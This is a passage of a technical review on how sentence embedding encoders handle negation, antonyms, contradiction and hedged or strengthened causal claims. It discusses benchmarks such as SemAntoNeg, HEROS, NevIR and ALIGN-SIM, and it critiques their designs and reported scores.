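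The random insertions also produce ungrammatical sentences. For "The drug can reduce pain", the method could make the negation "The drug can reduce not pain" and the control "The drug can the reduce pain". An encoder that has seen mostly fluent text may react to the broken grammar in both, so the curves may partly measure its tolerance of errors. Even a grammatical control may change the meaning, because "a bike" and "the bike" can mean different things. As a partial check, the researchers generated more grammatical negations for the English corpora with a rule from earlier work.

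The MPNET result also looks odd because some of its cosines were close to −1, so one inserted word nearly reversed the direction of the embedding. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position. But an MPNET encoder put the paraphrase closer than the foil in 70% of Li and colleagues' ChatGPT triplets, where the two sentences often differ by much more than an article. A fault in the set-up could also explain the result.

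### Should a contradicting sentence lie far from the original?

All of these scores reward an encoder for moving a foil away from the anchor, but whether the foil should lie far away depends on what "similar" means. "The door is open" and "The door is closed" can't both be true of the same door at the same time. If similarity means having the same content, they should lie far apart, and a program looking for evidence that the door is open should not treat the second sentence as support. If similarity means being related, they should lie close together, because both answer the same question about the door and someone searching for information about it would want to find both.

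Human ratings depend on the instructions that raters receive. In the work behind *SimLex-999* (2014), a set of word pairs with similarity ratings, people rated pairs from an older collection under instructions that separated similarity from mere association, and their ratings differed clearly from the original ones. Opposites score low under such instructions. *De-Conflated Semantic Representations* (2016) reports SimLex-999 ratings of 2.47 out of 10 for "sunset" and "sunrise" and 3.33 for "man" and "woman", about the same as for the loosely related "air" and "molecule" (3.05). When the researchers divided their system's similarity for antonyms by five, its rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.517 to 0.590.

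The main source of relatedness ratings for sentences is SICK, the dataset from the first section. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) reports the average ratings of its 1,424 contradicting pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. None averaged below 2, 8% fell between 2 and 3, 70% between 3 and 4, and 22% between 4 and 5. Only 61% of the neutral pairs scored above 3, though some of those pairs were unrelated sentences. SICK's raters thus found a sentence and its contradiction fairly closely related.

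Shared words are part of the reason. A baseline that measured only word overlap correlated at 0.63 with the SICK ratings. Most of the contradictions are plain negations, and one team in the task could detect 86.4% of them by looking for negative words. The ratings are therefore better evidence about negation than about other kinds of contradiction.

In *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation*, Zeidler, Opitz and Frank (2022) selected 877 SICK pairs that differ in a single respect, grouped them by type of change, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with an antonym averaged 0.614 and pairs with a negation 0.597, compared with 0.941 for near-synonyms and 0.976 for a change from active to passive.

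In the semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets, raters score sentence pairs for equivalence instead. The raters' guide for one of them, reproduced in *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025), defines 5 as complete equivalence and 0 as complete dissimilarity. In one example pair, "they" fly out of the nest in one sentence and into it in the other. The guide gives this pair a 2, the score for sentences that share some details but aren't equivalent. So even on an equivalence scale, a reversed sentence doesn't belong at the bottom.

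Zeidler and colleagues state that STS raters give antonyms and negations low scores, but their sample of 62 STS pairs contains neither. The nearest comparison is between pairs in which one word replaces another of the same kind, such as "cat" for "dog". These averaged 0.282 in the STS sample and 0.628 in SICK. The two sets contain only 20 and 35 such pairs, respectively, and use different sentences, so the gap is suggestive at best.

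Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, gives direct figures for contradictions. The thesis includes a corpus of 520 sentence pairs, each with ratings from ten people on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were:

- 3.77 for the 160 paraphrase pairs
- 1.45 for the 68 contradicting pairs
- 0.77 for pairs of sentences put together at random

Unlike foils, these contradictions share few words with the sentences they contradict. In one pair, one sentence says that modern assistants make finding data slower, and the other says that digital assistants greatly ease the flow of information. The paraphrases in the corpus also share few words, so wording alone is unlikely to explain why the contradictions scored so much lower. Wording could still explain part of the difference from SICK, where a contradiction often repeats nearly the whole sentence.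 Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the wording would require both kinds of rating for the same pairs.

Wording affects encoder scores too. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) reports a mean cosine of only 0.31 for the contradicting pairs in e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The two sentences in such a pair often have little in common, so the encoder may place them far apart simply because their words and topics differ. The result therefore doesn't show how it would treat two sentences that differ only in whether they use "reduce" or "increase".

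The 100 pairs of biomedical sentences in the BIOSSES benchmark are all either similar to some degree or unrelated. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) therefore describes the benchmark as unsuitable for testing whether an encoder captures contradictions.

### Order or distance

Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *ALIGN-SIM*, wrote their answer into the test itself. They set out five expectations that they consider natural to a human mind:

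- Sentences with similar meanings should be closer than random pairs.
- Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the embedding close to the original.
- A paraphrase should be closer than a copy of the sentence with an antonym.
- A negated sentence and an affirmative sentence with the same meaning should be close.
- A paraphrase should be closer than a copy with its words jumbled.

They illustrate the antonym expectation with a sentence about "fewer than a dozen FBI agents", which becomes "more than a dozen". They expect the embedding of the altered sentence to be "Diverse from Original", which is a demand for distance. The formula they use for the test is different:

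sim(*s*, *p*) − sim(*s*, *f*) > ε

An encoder passes an item if the paraphrase is closer to the original sentence than the foil is, by at least a margin ε. Triplet accuracy uses this condition with ε = 0. An encoder could pass with a cosine of 0.97 for the paraphrase and 0.93 for the foil, even though 0.93 is still high.

The researchers tested 13 encoders, eight of which used embeddings from large language models. For the five conventional encoders, most differences on pairs of Quora questions lay between −0.3 and 0, so the foil was usually closer than the paraphrase. Only LLaMA-2 separated the two to some extent. No encoder met all five expectations. Sensitivity to wording may again explain part of the antonym result, because the paraphrases were free rewordings.

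*ALIGN-SIM* also contains evidence that a fixed distance is a poor standard. For synonyms, Mahajan and colleagues multiplied each encoder's cosines by one minus its average cosine for random pairs, because encoders use the cosine scale differently. After this adjustment, the language model Bloom scored 0.005 on sentences with one word replaced by a synonym. The raw cosines must have been close to 1 and the average for random pairs about 0.995. Sentence-BERT scored as high as 0.909 on the same test, so its random pairs averaged at most about 0.09. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore a close match in Sentence-BERT but lower than the average for two random sentences in Bloom.

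The researchers didn't adjust the differences in the antonym test, where a margin of 0.1 is modest for Sentence-BERT and almost unreachable for Bloom. Triplet accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on which cosine is larger.

Checking the order within a triplet also requires less agreement about what similarity means. In SICK, 95% of the pairs in which one sentence entails the other scored between 4 and 5, compared with 22% of the contradictions. Kovatchev's raters also scored paraphrases far above contradictions. People tend to place a same-meaning sentence closer than a contradicting one whether they are judging relatedness or equivalence, so a test can require that order under either reading. AUROC assumes more, because it also rewards an encoder for scoring the paraphrases of one anchor above the foils of another. A test that requires a foil to fall below a certain cosine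 assumes that similarity means equivalence and that the encoder's scale is known.

The expected order is less certain for edits that don't contradict the anchor. In Zeidler and colleagues' SICK sample, pairs that differed by a more general or more specific word had an average rating of 0.863, not far below the 0.941 for near-synonyms. If a foil changes "can" to "will", a designer who has relatedness in mind could reasonably expect it to score almost the same as a paraphrase, while one who has equivalence in mind would expect a clear difference. Designers have to state which result they expect before anyone can call an encoder's scores wrong.

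## Do encoders notice an antonym or an inserted "not"?

Researchers should find it easiest to agree on how encoders should rank sentences edited with an antonym or a "not", because both edits usually make a sentence contradict its anchor. Yet in tests from 2022 and 2023, many popular encoders placed the contradicting sentence closer to the anchor than a faithful paraphrase. Some later encoders do much better, though still far from perfectly. An antonym and an added "not" often change the meaning in different ways, so the scores are easier to interpret once the effect of each edit is clear.

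### How opposites and "not" change the meaning

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "She is guilty" and "She is not guilty". Two statements are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are contraries because the soup may be lukewarm.

Adding "not" to a simple sentence produces its contradictory, but swapping in an antonym does so only for some pairs. "Guilty" and "innocent" have nothing between them, but "hot" and "cold" are gradable adjectives, and something can be neither. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) calls pairs like "hot" and "cold" polar antonyms, and words that fall between them, such as "moderate" between "fast" and "slow", mid antonyms.

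| Original | Antonym | Added "not" | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | innocent (contradictory) | not guilty (contradictory) | not innocent (same meaning) |
| hot | cold (contrary) | not hot (contradictory) | not cold (weaker claim) |

In the last column, negating an antonym restores the original meaning because the antonym reverses it and "not" reverses it back. The restoration is exact only when there is no middle ground between the two opposites. Soup that is "not cold" may be lukewarm, so "not cold" claims less than "hot". People use this gap for understatement, and Petcu and colleagues give the examples "Not bad!" for "Good!" and "I don't dislike cars" for "I like cars".

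The effect of "not" also depends on its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. The contradictory of "All the patients recovered" is "Not all the patients recovered", which is true if even one patient stayed ill. "None of the patients recovered" is only a contrary. "Some patients recovered" and "Some patients did not recover" don't conflict, and both are true after most trials. A program that inserts "not" after the subject would therefore sometimes produce a foil that doesn't contradict the original sentence.

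Affixes such as "un-", "in-" and "-less" negate only the word they attach to. Someone who is unhappy is sad, whereas someone who is not happy may just be in a neutral mood. An affix also replaces one word with another, while "not" adds a word, so the two affect measures based on shared words differently. Affixes may also be useful in training, as *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) found that they give language models a better grasp of negation than other cues do.

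### SemAntoNeg: two reversals that cancel out

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, turned this cancellation into a test called SemAntoNeg. Each item has an input sentence and three candidates, and the encoder passes if the candidate with the same meaning has the highest cosine with the input. One of their items has the input "I'm guilty":

| Candidate | Edit | Token Jaccard with the input |
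|---|---|---|
| I'm innocent | Antonym | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| I'm not guilty | Added "not" | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| I'm not innocent (correct) | Both | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The researchers started from 1.5 million sentence pairs in a corpus of subtitle paraphrases. They kept sentences that contained "not" and an adjective, looked up the adjective's antonym in WordNet and generated the other versions of each sentence. They then corrected grammatical errors by hand and removed adjective pairs that weren't real opposites, such as "hungry" and "thirsty". This left 788 examples with four sentences each. Each of the four serves once as the input, with the other three as candidates, which gives 3,152 items.

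They tested 114 publicly available encoders. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The table shows the range of scores for the four groups they analysed, defined by the encoders' fine-tuning data.

| Group | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 1.9% (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 81.2% (sentence-t5-xl) |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.03% (paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2) | 79.9% (paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2) |
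| Semantic textual similarity | 58.7% (stsb-distilroberta-base-v2) | 83.3% (stsb-bert-large) |
| Natural language inference | 66.6% (nli-distilroberta-base-v2) | 93.6% (roberta-large-nli-mean-tokens) |

The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded in its software library at the time, scored 1.9%. It got about 60 items right, whereas guessing would get about 1,050. Bad luck can't explain that gap, so something must have made the encoder score a wrong candidate above the correct one on nearly every item.

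The obvious explanation for the low scores is word overlap. The correct candidate differs from the input in two places and each wrong candidate in only one, so the correct one always has the lowest overlap. The candidate that only adds or removes "not" always has the highest, so a program that counted shared words would choose it every time and score 0%. Vahtola and colleagues checked the weak encoders' wrong answers. The four paraphrase encoders that scored below chance mostly chose the candidate that differed only in "not". all-roberta-large-v1 showed the same tendency, although its score of 35.4% looks like guessing.

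An encoder could also fail even though "not" changes its embeddings. Suppose that swapping the adjective moves the embedding a distance *a*, and that adding "not" moves it a distance *n* at right angles to the first move. The candidate with both edits then lies √(*a*² + *n*²) away, which is further than either wrong candidate. This encoder scores 0% because it represents the edits as two separate changes. To succeed, its layers have to combine them, so that "not innocent" ends up near "guilty". A low score is therefore good evidence that an encoder doesn't combine negation with the word it applies to, but weaker evidence that the embedding contains no information about "not".

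Encoders trained on natural language inference data probably do well because that data contains many contradictions and more negation than most paraphrase data. But a BERT encoder trained this way, which scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg, scored only 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where the best systems exceed 90%.

SemAntoNeg is also a narrow test. It has only 209 different adjectives, "good" appears in more than 270 inputs, and the negation is always "not" with an adjective. It also counts "That is not bad" as a paraphrase of "That is good", although "not bad" is weaker than "good". Some of its antonyms don't fit their sentences. The twelve best encoders all failed on the same 105 items, and 70 of these paired "possible" with "actual", as in "No, that's actual". Another 17 paired "the same" with "the other". These 87 items make up more than two-fifths of the best encoder's roughly 200 errors,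 so its score of 93.6% may understate its ability.

### HEROS: different edits at nearly equal overlap

In SemAntoNeg the correct answer always shares the fewest words with the input, so the test can't separate sensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to wording. HEROS, the set of 6,000 minimal pairs by Chiang and colleagues, comes closer to doing so. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each, with at most one content word changed. For "And that is why it is (or was) illegal", the versions were:

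- **Synonym:** "illegitimate" replaces "illegal".
- **Antonym:** "legal" replaces "illegal".
- **Random word:** "here", a word that BERT predicted for the gap, replaces "illegal".
- **Typo:** "illiegal" replaces "illegal".
- **Negated main verb:** "that is not why".
- **Negated target word:** "not illegal".

The researchers spent 72 hours choosing the synonyms and antonyms themselves, so this set avoids most of the wrong-sense errors that automatic methods make. They then measured the cosine similarity between the original and each version and adjusted it for the encoder's average cosine similarity on 250,000 random pairs. The table shows the average adjusted similarity for six of the 60 encoders.

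| Encoder and training | Synonym | Random word | Antonym | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.988 |
| SimCSE (BERT-base), unsupervised | 0.906 | 0.832 | 0.828 | 0.915 |
| SimCSE (BERT-base), inference data | 0.940 | 0.839 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| MiniLM L6, question–answer pairs | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.973 |
| MPNet base, paraphrase data | 0.934 | 0.809 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
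| Sentence-T5 xxl, question–answer and inference data | 0.939 | 0.766 | 0.654 | 0.662 |

The comparison between antonyms and random words is the most informative, because both edits replace one word and leave the same number of shared words. In the first two rows, both edits lower the similarity almost equally, so these encoders detect that a word has changed but not that the new word reverses the meaning. In the rows with inference or paraphrase data, an antonym lowers the similarity more than a random word does, which word overlap can't explain.

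Part of the high similarity in the "not" column is simple arithmetic, because inserting a word removes none of the original ones. In the crude model from the first section, where all words have unrelated vectors of equal length, replacing one word in a 13-word sentence gives a cosine of 12/13, or 0.92, while inserting one gives 13/√(13 × 14), or 0.96. GloVe's 0.988 is higher still, which suggests that "not" has very little weight in the average. MPNet's 0.707 is far below what arithmetic alone would give, so that encoder must respond strongly to the negation.

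Chiang and colleagues conclude that training data largely determine which edits an encoder is sensitive to. Training on question–answer pairs teaches an encoder to match questions with their answers, and "It is illegal" and "It is not illegal" answer the same question. Training on inference data uses contradictions as examples of texts that don't match. Retraining the unsupervised SimCSE encoder on inference data lowered the similarity between sentences and their negations from 0.915 to 0.778 and raised the similarity between synonyms.

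Adding other kinds of training data can undo this effect. The general-purpose encoders in the study learned from 1.17 billion sentence pairs, only 0.24% of which were inference data, and most of these encoders gave negated sentences a higher similarity than synonyms. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the problem. A general-purpose RoBERTa encoder and a DistilRoBERTa encoder trained on paraphrases had almost the same average on semantic textual similarity tests, 81.07 and 81.12, but they gave sentences with a negated main verb similarities of 0.884 and 0.734, respectively.

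Nearly all the encoders also gave a lower similarity when "not" applied to the main verb than when it applied elsewhere. In "You do not know how much that boosted my self-esteem", removing "not" from "know" changes the main claim, while negating "boosted" changes only what the person doesn't know. The encoders thus seem somewhat sensitive to the scope of "not", although the similarities usually differed by only a few hundredths.

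HEROS shows which edits change a sentence's embedding most, but it doesn't set a correct similarity for any pair. The paper's reason is that a sentence and its negation are different for paraphrase detection but may be similar for search.

### Negation in search

A search engine compares a short query with longer documents, and the wrong document may differ from the right one by only a few words. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests this case with 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph states that steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second states that this happened throughout the United States, Canada and elsewhere in the Americas.

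For each paragraph, crowd workers wrote one query that only that paragraph could answer. They could not use words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so a system couldn't succeed just by matching words. A system passes a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. Guessing each ranking at random would pass 25% of pairs. Three people each ranked ten test pairs and made no mistakes.

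None of the sentence encoders scored above 12%, and most scored between 5% and 10%. Scores below 25% are what insensitivity to negation should produce, and they don't mean that the encoders usually get negation backwards. The two paragraphs, at about 113 words each, had nearly identical embeddings, and an encoder typically ranked the same one first for both queries. It therefore got one query right and one wrong, which counts as a failure. A system that ignored negation entirely and always ranked the same paragraph first for both queries would score 0%.

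Cross-encoders, which read the query and the document together and output one score, did better, and the best reached 50.6%. They are too slow to compare a query with millions of documents, so search engines mostly use them to reorder a short list that a faster system has found.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and closely matched the original scores. They then added newer systems:

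| System | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (older) | Sentence encoder | 8.1% |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 (older) | Sentence encoder | 11.1% |
| RepLlama | Sentence encoder | 13.0% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Sentence encoder | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Sentence encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Sentence encoder | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
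| OpenAI o3-mini | Language model that compares both documents | 77.3% |

Among the encoders that produce one embedding per text, only GritLM beat guessing. RepLlama and gte-Qwen2-7B also have about seven billion parameters, so size doesn't explain GritLM's lead. Another encoder built on the same Mistral model scored 19.7%. GritLM also learned to generate text, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may have helped, though they didn't test this.

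### Which types of negation are hardest?

A single NevIR score combines results on different types of negation. Petcu and colleagues separate these types in a taxonomy with two main branches. In the first, an operator such as a word or prefix reverses part of the sentence. In the second, the negation is part of a word's meaning.

| Type | Branch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | Operator | films that do *not* feature Tom Hanks |
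| Exclusion by exception | Operator | films with Tom Hanks *besides* Forrest Gump |
| Exclusion by quantifier | Operator | *all* films against *no* films |
| Affixal | Operator | films with *un*happy endings |
| Implicit | Word meaning | films that *failed* people's expectations |
| Contrasting | Word meaning | running *fast* against running *slow* |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,505 sets of two queries and two matching documents covering all these types, and scored them the same way as NevIR. Sentence encoders did poorly on every type, except for Sentence-T5, which also did well on SemAntoNeg and HEROS. Most cross-encoders did well on every type.

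Results for exceptions differed significantly from those for all the other types. An exception removes items from a set instead of contradicting a statement. A page about *Forrest Gump* fits most of a query for Tom Hanks films other than *Forrest Gump*, because it is about a Tom Hanks film.

These figures are rough because some of the encoders' apparent errors may be errors in the data. When two annotators checked 5% of the generated items, they matched documents to queries as intended only 71% to 77% of the time.

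Petcu and colleagues also used a language model to sort NevIR's 225 validation pairs by type. They found 79 sentential, 54 affixal and 44 implicit negations, 31 pairs with no negation under their taxonomy, and 17 pairs of other types. The systems did better on sentential negation than on affixal or implicit negation, so an explicit "not" is easier for them than a negation inside a word, at least in these long paragraphs.

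### What has improved in newer encoders

Newer encoders are better at detecting an explicit negation. *ALEE*, which tested recent multilingual encoders, found negation the easiest of its four edits on all three datasets, while antonyms were about as hard as the other two edits. In HEROS, by contrast, most of the general-purpose and unsupervised encoders moved a sentence's embedding less for an inserted "not" than for an antonym. The two tests differ in design, so better encoders may not explain all of the change.

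The gains are less visible in long documents. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model edit documents so that they supported the opposite of one claim. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". The benchmark contains 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. For each search system, the researchers compared the two documents' scores for the same query, using only pairs in which both documents were among the system's first 1,000 results. This left between 28,952 and 47,054 pairs per system.

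When less than 2% of the text had changed, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58.1% of pairs and jina-embeddings-v5-text-small in 56.3%. The median difference between the two scores was only 0.01 for Qwen3 and rounded to 0.00 for Jina. BM25, an older formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, put the original first in 83.9%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 separates the two versions better. Its scores do, but that is little evidence that it tracks meaning, because BM25 does not represent what "not" does. An edit can lower a document's BM25 score just by removing a query word or lengthening the document. The queries are also general topics that need not favor either version, so a result near 50% isn't necessarily wrong. The very small differences are better evidence that reversing one claim barely changes the embedding of a whole document.

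Some of the edits were also imperfect. Two annotators checked 120 of the pairs, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of them, the other in only 58%.

### Is the negation missing or just outweighed?

A high cosine similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and its negation has two possible explanations. The embeddings may not encode the negation, or they may encode it in a way that has little effect on the cosine. A new way of comparing embeddings could fix the second problem but not the first.

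To illustrate the second case, suppose an embedding has three numbers, for topic, negation and wording. The negation number is 0.2 in an affirmative sentence and −0.2 in a negated one.

| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with anchor | Cosine after tripling the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (1, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Negated copy | (1, −0.2, 0) | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase | (1, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.92 |

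The negated copy has a higher cosine similarity to the original sentence than the paraphrase does. But a program could identify every negation correctly from the sign of the second number in each embedding alone. Tripling that number in every embedding gives the paraphrase the higher similarity.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in CLIP, a pair of encoders that place texts and images in the same space. CLIP ranked images almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", it scored an image without the object above an image with it in only 12% of comparisons.

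To find out whether the text embedding contained the negation, the researchers split it into two parts:

**t** = **t**ₛₚₐₙ + **t**⊥

The first part points along the embedding of the plain concept, such as "a dog". The second part, **t**⊥, is the remainder, at right angles to the first. An image's score is the sum of its scores for the two parts. When the researchers multiplied **t**⊥ by increasing factors, the share of correct comparisons for "no X" rose from 12% to about 66%.

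A second check supports this result. The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. CLIP's text encoder therefore represents negation fairly consistently, but the concept affects the score much more.

Even with amplification, the ranking reaches 66%, well short of the 88% CLIP achieves when it only has to detect whether an object is present. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it didn't help. CLIP also compares text with images, which have no direct counterpart to "not", so the balance could differ when both inputs are text.

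Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, tested text search with queries that combine conditions, such as "A but not B". For each document, they measured how the score changed when they added "not B" to the query "A", and how it changed when they added "B" instead. If an encoder handled exclusion correctly, the two changes should usually have opposite signs. In three text encoders, the changes had the same sign in 69% to 78% of cases and their typical sizes were about equal, so adding "not B" mostly had the effect of adding "B".

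Vexler and colleagues therefore apply the "not" outside the encoder. For "A but not B", their method measures how much adding "B" to the query "A" changes a document's score, then subtracts that change, scaled by how well the document matches "B". On NevIR, this raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 25.6% to 50.8% without retraining the encoder. The formula supplies the negation, so this gain doesn't show that the embeddings contain it. Truong and colleagues instead trained MPNet on negated sentences, which raised its NevIR score from 8.1% to 40.6%. Embeddings of the same size can therefore hold much more information about negation than the original MPNet's did.

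An encoder can more easily record that a sentence contains a "not" than what the "not" applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested the text side of CLAP and WAVE-7B, two systems that match descriptions with sounds. In both, the negated sentence was at least as close to the affirmative one as to a paraphrase. In WAVE-7B, negating a sentence moved its embedding only 12% as far as changing the sound it described.

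WAVE-7B gave a similarity of 0.90 to sentences that mention the same sounds but negate different ones, almost the same as the 0.91 it gave when only the mentioned sounds had to match. Its embeddings represent which sounds a sentence mentions much better than which of them are absent. Amplifying a general "not" signal can't recover which sounds are absent if the encoder never recorded it.

Language models that generate text have a similar gap. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had a sensitivity to negation of 97% to 99%, but they preferred the right answer to negated prompts only 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% for affirmative prompts. Negation affected their output, but often not enough to change the answer.

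## Do encoders notice when a causal claim is made stronger?

Changing "may reduce" to "will reduce" makes a claim stronger without changing its direction, whereas an antonym or an added "not" usually reverses it. Few researchers have tested sentence encoders on this kind of edit. The most detailed experiment used classifiers, and the direct evidence on encoders comes from small tests of hedging, which means softening a claim with words such as "may" or "probably". In those tests, most hedged claims had embeddings very close to those of the unhedged versions.

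### Four levels of causal claim

Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, sorted over 3,000 sentences from the conclusions of medical papers into four levels. The cue words in the table come from *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which uses the same levels.

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship | No link, or a denial of one | The drug had no effect on pain. |
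| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" | Use of the drug was associated with less pain. |
| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" | The drug may reduce pain. |
| Direct causal | "increase", "lead to", "effective in" | The drug reduces pain. |

The four-level scale simplifies an older seven-level scale, described by Tan and colleagues, that separates "can cause" from an unconditional claim. The four-level scale counts "can" followed by a causal verb as directly causal, so changing "can reduce" to "will reduce", as in this report's first example of causal strengthening, makes the claim stronger without changing its level. Changing "may reduce" to "will reduce" moves it up one level.

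Making a causal claim one level stronger can change what a reader does. Suppose a study finds that people who take a drug report less pain. Saying the drug is "associated with" less pain leaves open the possibility that these people had milder pain to begin with, whereas saying it "reduces" pain implies that taking it would help. Yu and colleagues call causal readings of correlational findings a major type of misinformation in science communication.

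Dropping a "may" can also mislead. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan. A language model's paraphrase presented the disease as the explanation, which could lead a doctor to start treating it too early.

### Rules for strengthening a claim

Tan and colleagues wrote rules that turn conditional causal sentences into direct ones by editing modal verbs such as "may" or "could". The table shows how many sentences each rule converted.

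| Pattern | Edit | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "can", "may" or "might" becomes "will"; "could" or "should" becomes "would" | physical therapy *may* → *will* help prevent weakness | 98 |
| Modal with "be" | Both words become "was" | a gene variant *could be* → *was* involved in regulating a protein | 42 |
| Modal with "have" | Both words become "had" | people with celiac disease *might have* → *had* increased intestinal permeability | 21 |
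| Modal with an adverb | The modal changes and the adverb disappears | rehabilitation *can possibly* → *will* improve the outlook after lung cancer surgery | 13 |

Together, the rules converted 174 of the 213 conditional causal sentences. The other 39 probably include sentences that hedge without a modal verb, for example with "appears to".

One of their examples changes "may" to "will" in the sentence "Moreover, TT genotype may reduce the risk of CAD in diabetic patients". A genotype is a person's particular combination of gene variants, and CAD is coronary artery disease. The edit turns a possible benefit into a predicted one. It changes one word in twelve, giving a token Jaccard of 0.85.

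The rules have some faults. "Would" is less firm than "will", so changing "could" to "would" may not produce a direct claim. Sentences that already contain "would" don't change, and at least three entered the edited set as exact copies of the originals with a different label. The rule for adverbs would also delete "not", which is tagged as an adverb, and so turn "may not reduce" into "will reduce", reversing the claim instead of strengthening it. The rule for "be" always produces "was", even after a plural subject.

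### What the classifiers missed

Tan and colleagues tested two classifiers that assign each sentence to one of the four levels. Both used BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. One passed BioBERT's output to a small neural network, and the other to a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by drawing a boundary between them. The researchers trained both classifiers on original sentences, then trained them again with half of the edited sentences added, and used the other half as the test. The table shows the percentage of edited test sentences that each classifier labelled correctly.

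| Test sentences | Training data | Neural network | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 strengthened | Originals only | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| 87 strengthened | Originals and strengthened sentences | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| 190 negated | Originals only | 12.6% | 10.5% |
| 190 negated | Originals and negated sentences | 73.7% | 73.2% |

Both classifiers scored about 89% on ordinary sentences and 12 to 15 points lower on strengthened ones. Training on strengthened sentences recovered most of the loss, though each gain was only 10 or 12 more correct sentences out of 87. Negation lowered accuracy far more, with 157 of the 190 negated sentences labelled as causal.

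Tan and colleagues suspect that the classifiers had memorized causal words. Relying on these words would lower scores on negated sentences, which still contain words such as "effective", but raise scores on strengthened sentences, where the causal verb indicates the right label. The higher scores on strengthened sentences are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers distinguish a possibility from a certainty.

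The experiment doesn't measure cosine similarity in general-purpose encoders. A classifier trained on these four levels can learn to rely on whatever part of BioBERT's output reflects the modal verb. Cosine similarity isn't trained this way, so a difference that a classifier can easily use may barely affect it. The researchers also tried contrastive training with the edited sentences as non-matches, which is closer to how encoders are trained. It brought no improvement, but they judged it by classification accuracy, not similarity.

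### Direct evidence on encoders

The few direct tests of encoders cover hedging, not the step from "is associated with" to "causes". One test labelled "causal", from Jina AI, a company that makes encoders, swaps cause and effect without changing the strength of the claim. The company's encoder gave a cosine of 0.90 to the pair "The rising temperature melted the snow" and "The melting snow cooled the temperature".

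Tests of hedging are still relevant, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two sentences. A pair with "may" in one sentence and "will" in the other gets the same score whether the edit removed the hedge or added it.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, a study of how AI agents store memories, Kwon (2026) measured the effect of hedges by comparing the claim "Alice's clearance is admin" with other versions of it. The encoder was BGE-small, a compact model that some memory systems use.

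| Version compared with the flat claim | Cosine |
|---|---|
| With "might" or "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| With "probably" | 0.91 |
| Equally confident paraphrase | 0.90 |
| Different fact: Alice is a viewer | 0.86 |
| Negation | 0.78 |
| With "but never verified" | 0.73 |

The encoder placed three of the hedged versions slightly closer to the flat claim than it placed an equally confident paraphrase. Each would count as a failure in a triplet test, though by a margin of only 0.01 or 0.02. The version with "but never verified" was further from the flat claim than the negation was, perhaps because the hedge adds several words. These figures come from one encoder and one kind of non-causal claim.

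Kwon also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the embeddings. It separated hedged from confident claims perfectly, including claims about people or things that were not in its training data. BGE-small's embeddings therefore encode the hedge, but it has little effect on cosine similarity. Alshehri and colleagues found the same pattern for negation in CLIP.

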